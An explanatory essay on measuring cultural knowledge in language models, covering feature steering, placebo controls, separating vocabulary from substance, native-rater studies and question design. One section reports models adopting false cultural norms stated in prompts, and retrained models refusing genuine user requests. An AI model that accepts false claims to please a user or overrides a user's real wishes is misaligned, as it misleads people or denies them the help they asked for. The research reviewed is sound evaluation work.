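Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, collected 4,334 statements about the cultures of 22 countries and removed the countries' names. A simple classifier given only the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B could often identify which country a statement was about. Its F1 score, averaged over the countries, was 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing.

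They then used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable idea, such as tea or olive oil. To find the cultural ones, they calculated the mutual information between each feature *A* and the country *C*:

*I*(*A*; *C*) = sum over all *a* and *c* of *P*(*a*, *c*) log [*P*(*a*, *c*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*c*))].

Suppose half the statements are about Greece and half are about Japan. A feature that is active for every statement about Greece and none about Japan has 1 bit of mutual information with the country, because it fully identifies which country the statement is about. A feature that is active for half the statements about each country has 0 bits.

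Adding a country's typical pattern of features to a model's activity steers its writing towards that country. Two AI judges compared stories that Gemma-2-9B wrote with this steering to stories it wrote when the prompt only stated the user's country. They preferred the steered stories for faithfulness to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted stories in 24%. For the rarity of the cultural details, the figures were 53% and 17%. The model evidently held more unusual local knowledge than the prompt brought out.

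That finding is about association and needn't imply any depth of understanding. The method selects whatever distinguishes one country from the others, which is also how people tend to compile lists of regional terms. An olive feature can identify Greece even if the model can't explain how Greeks use olives at Easter. A custom that Greece shares with its neighbours would contribute little, however much it matters to Greeks. Steering might therefore raise both scores by making the model mention more distinctive details, but a rare detail can be as badly misplaced as a common one. Native raters would have to read the stories to settle this.

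*The Culture Within* is more relevant to understanding because it tests how a model uses a norm. The researchers told each model the country and then added a false statement about it, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts as soon as they receive them. The share of advice that matched the real norm fell to 17.6% for Llama, 16.2% for Gemma and 42.9% for Qwen. All three did worse than when they weren't told the country.

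To find out whether the models had lost the correct norm, the researchers stopped them from drawing on the words of the false statement while they wrote the answer. In cases that a model had got right when told only the country, Llama gave the right advice 25.5% of the time after reading the false statement, and 88.9% of the time once the researchers had blocked it. For Gemma, the share rose from 17.6% to 85.7%. Blocking the statement helped much less where a model hadn't known the norm to begin with, so the models still had the knowledge but had not used it.

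The models' advice depended on how the prompt presented the false norm. They gave the right advice at most 7.5% of the time when the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, and 43% to 91% of the time when the user expressed doubt about it. An Indonesian who read the same claim in a guidebook would probably think the guidebook was wrong.

Training the models on good answers about each country improved their ordinary advice but made them even more likely to accept a false norm. They learned to resist false norms only when the training included such norms and their corrections. This taught them how to treat claims about a culture, and they then gave the right advice 85% to 93% of the time, even for countries left out of the training.

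Resisting isn't always right, though. The norms come from one reference work, describe whole countries and were all tested in English. Plenty of Indonesian families may open presents at once, and someone who tells a chatbot about their own family's custom knows more about it than the chatbot does. The researchers found that the retrained models were also less willing to go along with a genuine request from a person in the situation, even though a host should probably open a present if the guest asks.

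## How can an evaluator separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of substance?

Tests of explanation and application give no credit for regional terms. An evaluator can directly test whether an existing score, such as an AI judge's grade, depends on these terms by running an experiment that changes an answer's vocabulary and substance separately.

### Four versions of one answer

Suppose the host of the Indonesian birthday party asks a chatbot what to do with a guest's present, which the host should open later. The evaluator writes four answers.

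| | No regional terms | Regional terms |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Thank your guest, put the present aside and open it later. | Say *terima kasih*, put the *kado* aside and open it later. |
| Wrong | Thank your guest and open the present straight away. | Say *terima kasih* and open the *kado* straight away. |

*Terima kasih* means "thank you" and a *kado* is a present, so the Indonesian words don't change the advice. Every scoring method then grades all four answers. If *R* and *W* stand for right and wrong, and *p* and *t* for plain and with terms, the two effects are

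vocabulary effect = [(*Rt* − *Rp*) + (*Wt* − *Wp*)] / 2

substance effect = [(*Rp* − *Wp*) + (*Rt* − *Wt*)] / 2.

The vocabulary effect is the average change in score when the evaluator adds regional terms, and the substance effect is the average change when they correct the error. The scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented scores | Right, plain | Right, terms | Wrong, plain | Wrong, terms | Vocabulary effect | Substance effect |
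|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Native raters | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.05 | 2.75 |
| AI judge | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The word list's scores change only with vocabulary. For the native raters, the vocabulary effect is (0.2 − 0.3) / 2 = −0.05 and the substance effect is (2.5 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.75. An evaluator should publish all four scores as well as the effects, because the average of −0.05 hides that the terms raised the right answer's score by 0.2 and lowered the wrong answer's by 0.3. The invented judge's scores do depend on substance, but it still scores the wrong answer with terms (3.7) above the right answer without them (3.5).

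A real experiment would need many questions, perhaps 40. Someone who saw all four versions of an answer would guess the experiment's purpose, so each rater should see only one version per question. If the evaluator rotates the versions across questions, every rater still grades ten answers of each kind.

This arrangement also helps with the national differences in rating habits that Oh and colleagues describe. A rater who adds half a point to every score raises all four averages equally, which leaves both effects unchanged. A rater who keeps to the middle of the scale shrinks both effects, so their ratio is easier to compare between countries than either effect alone.

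### Edits that change two things at once

Vocabulary and substance are easy to separate in the gift example because the advice doesn't depend on any Indonesian word. They are often harder to separate in the examples that Bhagat and colleagues collected from readers of AI-generated stories. One story set in Kolkata called the decorative art at a wedding *rangoli*, a term used across India, but a reader wanted *alpana*, the Bengali term. An evaluator who made a "plain" version by replacing *alpana* with "decorations" would remove correct information along with the word. A description such as "the patterns that Bengali families paint on the floor" keeps more of the content, but it is longer, and "Bengali" is also a regional term.

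A paraphrase can also remove a mistake or make it easier to notice. In another story, a wedding guest wore a *mundavalya*, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. "The guest wore traditional jewellery" removes the error, while "the guest wore the ornament reserved for the couple" makes it obvious even to someone who knows nothing about weddings in Maharashtra. No plain version keeps the error as hard to notice as it was in the original.

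Sometimes the error is in the regional terms themselves, so removing them also removes the error. In a story set in Amritsar, one meal includes *rajma chawal* and *sarson ka saag* with *roti*. Each dish belongs there, but people don't usually eat them all together.

The design therefore works better for mistakes about what people do, such as when they open a present, than for mistakes of connotation or missing detail. Two local people should check that each plain version has the same content as the version it is paired with. The evaluator should drop the pairs that fail and report how many, because the results will apply only to the kinds of knowledge covered by the remaining pairs.

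Adding regional terms can also make an answer longer, and some judges favour length. A fifth version, with the same number of added words but all of them culturally neutral, would test for this. If regional terms raised a judge's score by 1.0 and neutral padding raised it by 0.7, only 0.3 would be due to the terms being regional.

### Placebos

Neutral padding works like a placebo in a medical trial, which shows how much patients would have changed without the active drug. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to prompts in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*. They gave Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 a detail about a person and then asked a multiple-choice question. These models are old, so the results are now of historical interest.

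Each cultural detail was a country, a personal name, a food or a word for a relative. Each placebo was an illness, a hobby, a programming language, a planet or a house number. The researchers used 30 examples of each kind of detail, five wordings and 50 questions from each of four tests. Culture should matter for two of the tests, including one on regional etiquette, but not for the two on science and everyday morality.

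A model that handled the details sensibly would change its answers most when a cultural detail came with a cultural question, and very little otherwise. Only GPT-4 came close. The other models varied about as much with placebos as with cultural details. Llama changed 7 of its 50 science answers when the prompt mentioned India and 14 when the prompt mentioned *biryani*. When the prompt said that someone was learning the programming language Groovy, Llama rated picking a neighbour's prized roses as acceptable, partly because the sentence was grammatical. It rated the same act as unacceptable when the prompt named Java instead.

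Llama's answers also nearly always opened with cultural markers, such as "Hola! As a person from Argentina". These openings show that the country affected the wording, but not that it improved the answers.

The experiment measured how much the answers varied but not whether they became more accurate, and a competent model's answers on etiquette should vary a lot. At least one cultural detail was also wrong, since the word for a relative that stood for Japan was *qi*, which appears to be the Mandarin for "wife" (the Japanese is *tsuma*). In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues limit their doubts about cultural prompting to models that are unstable when a prompt contains arbitrary details. They add that some of the supposedly neutral questions were culturally sensitive.

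Later studies support the need for a control. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested GPT-4o and a Claude model on rating tasks. Placebo details sometimes shifted the ratings at least as much as demographic ones, but only the demographic details shifted them systematically. The size of a shift is therefore not enough to show that a model has used a cultural detail. Oh and colleagues cite a similar result from *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), where irrelevant changes to a prompt's style altered models' survey answers as much as cultural cues did.

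A comparison without a placebo is hard to interpret, especially if it changes several things at once. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025) removed both the country's name and a passage about its norms from prompts. For Brazil, the average distance between the models' answers and the target rose by 31.2%. The name is vocabulary and the passage is substance, so removing them one at a time would have shown which mattered.

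*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), a study of 23 models, includes two other controls. It compares each model's judgments with a group's own ratings before adding any description of the group, to measure how closely they match by default. It also repeats the test with a very different prompt format to check whether the result depends on the wording.

In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out that writing as a member of a group is harder than telling groups apart, because there are many more possible answers. They reverse the usual task and have the model tell groups apart. An evaluator who did this would need to hide regional terms such as *biryani*, or a model could succeed just by recognising them.

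### Finding realistic mistakes

An experiment needs mistakes to plant in the wrong versions, and the most realistic ones come from people who know the culture. Qadri and colleagues let participants decide what counted as a mistake, and deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Each participant suggested pictures from their own experience, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. Participants commented on the results individually, then discussed them in a four-hour workshop.

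Their objections included faults that a list of correct objects would miss. A participant in Pakistan noticed that women at the Press Club, where women go to protest, were wearing jewellery as if they were on a picnic. One in India objected to people boating at a *gurudwara*, a Sikh place of worship. Others struggled to explain what was wrong and said only that a picture had a "vibe". A written scoring guide would probably leave such objections out. The workshops are therefore better at finding mistakes than at measuring how common they are.

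Bhagat and colleagues followed a similar first stage with a larger count. They ran focus groups with nine people and surveys with 15 more, and sorted the complaints into seven categories. One participant said of the clichés, "I would say the writer is not from India". Another asked why a story put so much emphasis on the smell of jasmine.

The researchers then recruited 108 annotators from 71 places in India. Each read five stories of about 1,000 words set in their own city, town or village, some in English and some in their own language. They highlighted each misrepresentation, assigned it a category and explained the problem. They marked 2,925 passages in 540 stories, an average of 5.4 per story.

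The headline figure, that 88% of stories contained a misrepresentation, includes mistakes in language and logic. The English stories averaged 0.8 cultural inaccuracies each, not counting clichés, unlikely scenes and oversimplifications. In the languages with the least training text, the total number of mistakes was about four times as high as in English, but cultural inaccuracies fell to 0.4 per story. The researchers attribute the fall to vocabulary, as these stories mentioned fewer culture-specific items and so had fewer to get wrong. An evaluator who counted only cultural inaccuracies might conclude that the models understood Indian cultures better in Odia or Sindhi than in English.

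GPT-4 extracted the culture-specific items from each story, and the annotators rated how relatable they found the story. Dividing the number of mistakes by the number of items corrects for differences in how many items the stories contain.

| Model | Items per story | Share misrepresented | Relatability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
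| Gemma 3 27B | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Aya 32B | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |

Bhagat and colleagues treat the number of items as a sign of cultural richness, but Aya's stories had 50% more items than Llama's and readers found them less relatable. Across the six models, relatability has a rank correlation of 0.41 with the number of items and 0.90 with the share of items that were correct. Six models are very few, and some agreement is likely because the same people marked the mistakes and gave the ratings. Still, the pattern is consistent with readers caring more about whether local items are used correctly than about how many there are.

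Within individual stories, the correlation between the number of mistakes and relatability was weaker, at −0.27, so an evaluator can't use one in place of the other.

### Knowing a fact and still getting it wrong

GPT-4.1 also turned annotators' comments into standalone questions to test knowledge. For example, one story placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, and an annotator noted that it is at the Khongjom War Memorial. The resulting question was where in Manipur the statue is. After 61 people checked and corrected the questions, 1,683 remained.

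Bhagat and colleagues also scored each model on the questions based on its own stories, because the overall scores don't show whether a model could supply the particular facts it had got wrong. In English, GPT-4.1 answered 75.7% of these questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.0%. In Indian languages, the figures were 56.7% and 72.2%. So both models could usually supply a fact they had misrepresented in a story.

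These figures probably overstate the models' knowledge. Each question shows which fact is relevant, and some give further help. For example, the question of which of three Odia dishes people don't usually serve at wedding feasts reveals that one of them is out of place. True-or-false and multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing, make up 43% of the English set but only 28% of the Indian-language set. This could account for part of the gap between the languages. When two people checked the same question, they agreed only 68.5% of the time on whether it had a single answer.

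More than half the questions ask for a single word, which is hard to guess. A longer list of Indian foods and festivals would not fix mistakes about facts the models can already recall.

### Questions that don't reveal the country

Regional terms in a question can affect the result as much as those in an answer. If a question names Portugal, the model can use the name to identify which country's facts to use. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, wrote 327 questions in Portuguese that avoid this. Under their guidelines, question writers should avoid naming the country or using proper names, and should ask only what anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. They can ask "Who was the first king?" but not about "the Venice of Portugal."

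For comparison, Branco and colleagues adapted 232 questions from BLEnD, an existing test whose questions usually name the country. BLEnD reused questions by translating them and changing the country, which produced one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. Branco and colleagues ran both tests with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese context.

| Model | New test, no instruction | New test, with instruction | BLEnD questions, no instruction | BLEnD questions, with instruction |
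|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

Gervásio is a version of Llama with further training for European Portuguese. It beat Llama by 14 points on the new questions without the instruction, but by less than 2 points on the BLEnD questions. Branco and colleagues conclude that their test is better at identifying models specialised in a culture.

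But with the instruction, the order reverses and Llama leads by 2.4 points. This suggests that Gervásio had led because it answered as if the user were Portuguese, not because it had more knowledge of Portugal. The researchers describe the higher scores as inflated, but it seems more accurate to say that they measure knowledge, while the lower scores measure both knowledge and default assumptions. Both matter, but a chatbot with users in Brazil, Angola and Portugal has no good reason to interpret "the first king" as Portugal's.

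The new test is also closer to trivia than its title suggests. It asks about kings, election years and World Cup wins, which are in any encyclopedia, and much of the difficulty comes from not naming the country in the question. The guidelines favour questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong, which lowers scores by design. The scoring program accepts any answer that contains the correct string, so a model could pass by naming several kings. An evaluator who used this method would need to reject responses that give more than one answer.

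### Communities that no test covers

Such questions can't cover every community, however carefully researchers write them. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that the questions therefore test the wrong ability. They extend a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps a cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns of the messages well enough to impersonate one of the correspondents without knowing what the messages mean.

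In the new version, several pairs of friends take turns using the cable, and each pair has its own shared history. The octopus learns to imitate the pairs it has overheard. When a new pair arrives, the octopus could refuse to answer, bluff with patterns learned from other pairs, or stop at fixed intervals to study new messages. Saha and colleagues would prefer it to notice that the new pair is different, keep the conversation going and learn quickly. They argue that every model will keep encountering new pairs, because region, religion, age and occupation combine into endless small cultures.

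They divide the ability to cope with this into two parts. The first, variational awareness, is recognising that a custom differs between places, even without knowing every local version. The second, explication and negotiation, is explaining assumptions and asking the user for missing information.

They measure the first part by comparing a model's uncertainty (entropy) before and after a question names a country. For example, about two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left, so the entropy should be about 0.92 bits when the question names no country.

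Once the question names Kenya, the uncertainty should fall to 0, because everyone there drives on the left. The awareness score, Δ, is the uncertainty without a country minus the uncertainty with one, so it should be positive for customs that vary by country.

In a demonstration with Llama-3.1-8B and 25 questions, the average Δ was positive only for the United States (0.094). It was slightly negative for China and India, and lower for Kenya (−0.114) and Iran (−0.293). Naming Iran lowered the model's certainty more often than it raised it. Yet the model's accuracy was higher for Iran (44%) than for the United States (36%), so the score measures something different from factual knowledge. The demonstration illustrates the method but is weak evidence about models in general, because it used one small model and the results varied widely between questions.

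The claim that this ability matters more than stored knowledge is harder to accept in full. A model needs to know that funerals differ to recognize when to ask about one, and a user in Jakarta would soon tire of explaining Indonesian customs to a chatbot. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that relying on stored knowledge may be practical in the short term. Their argument is strongest for small or changing communities, where nobody has written the facts down. Most scoring methods also fail to measure this ability. "Does your family open presents in front of guests?" may be the best reply to the Indonesian host, but a word list or an answer key would give it no credit because it contains no regional terms and states no facts.

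### Native raters, disagreement and cost

Nationality alone doesn't make someone a suitable rater. In the Pakistani workshop run by Qadri and colleagues, a participant from Skardu described egg contests at the festival of Nauroz, while another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. Bhagat and colleagues dealt with this by matching each story to the annotator's own town and language. Someone who left a region decades ago might also approve an outdated picture of it. An Indian participant said that her mother and grandmother covered their heads but that women in her area no longer do. An evaluator should report where the raters live, where they grew up and, where relevant, their age, religion or class.

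Telling a model to answer as a member of the group is not a safe substitute. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues) tested nine models on judgments of politeness and offensiveness. Without examples to learn from, most models made predictions that were closest to the judgments of White participants.

Even well-chosen raters will disagree, sometimes about what a good answer should do, and additional facts would not settle that kind of disagreement. In Pakistan, one participant thought pictures of women should show the traditional clothes that most women wear in the bazaar. Another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society". A third said that ambassadors would want a spotless Pakistan, but that the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles.

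Averaging the ratings would hide disagreements between raters. Ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have the same mean as four ratings of 3, but the first answer divides the community, while nobody much likes the second. Evaluators should publish the individual ratings with the reasons for them. Discussion can change people's minds, so raters should record a judgment alone before they talk, and the evaluator should report the judgments from before and after the discussion. Measuring disagreement also requires more than one rater per answer. The Indian study had 108 people read five stories each, which covers 540 stories only once, so it can't show how often two neighbours would have marked the same passage.

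Rater pay need not be the main expense. Bhagat and colleagues paid each annotator ₹1,000 for two hours' work, which comes to ₹108,000 (a little over $1,000), or ₹200 per story. That excludes training, the annotation software, the people who checked the questions and the researchers' own time. Workshops cost more per judgment because researchers have to recruit through local partners, then transcribe, translate and interpret hours of discussion. A sensible compromise is to hold a few workshops to learn which mistakes matter, then use individual ratings to count them.

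### A short procedure

1. Choose questions that people in the community would ask, and decide who the reader is. Give this information to both the chatbot and the local people who will write answers for comparison.
2. Collect answers from at least several dozen local people, and publish the list of regional terms before counting. Report terms per answer and per 1,000 words. This is the human baseline.
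3. Count the chatbot's regional terms in the same way. Report the difference from the baseline as a description of its vocabulary, not as a mark for quality.
4. Mix the chatbot's answers with the human ones and have at least three native raters grade the substance without knowing who wrote which. Ask them to mark thin and thick errors, and separately to mark any regional term that adds nothing.
5. Write four versions of a sample of answers, plus one with neutral padding. Have local people check that the edits changed only what they were meant to change.
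6. Run every automatic score on these versions and publish its vocabulary and substance effects. If the vocabulary effect is large and the substance effect small, don't use that score to measure understanding.
7. Publish the vocabulary and substance results side by side without adding them together, along with the spread of the ratings, the raters' backgrounds, and the model versions and dates.
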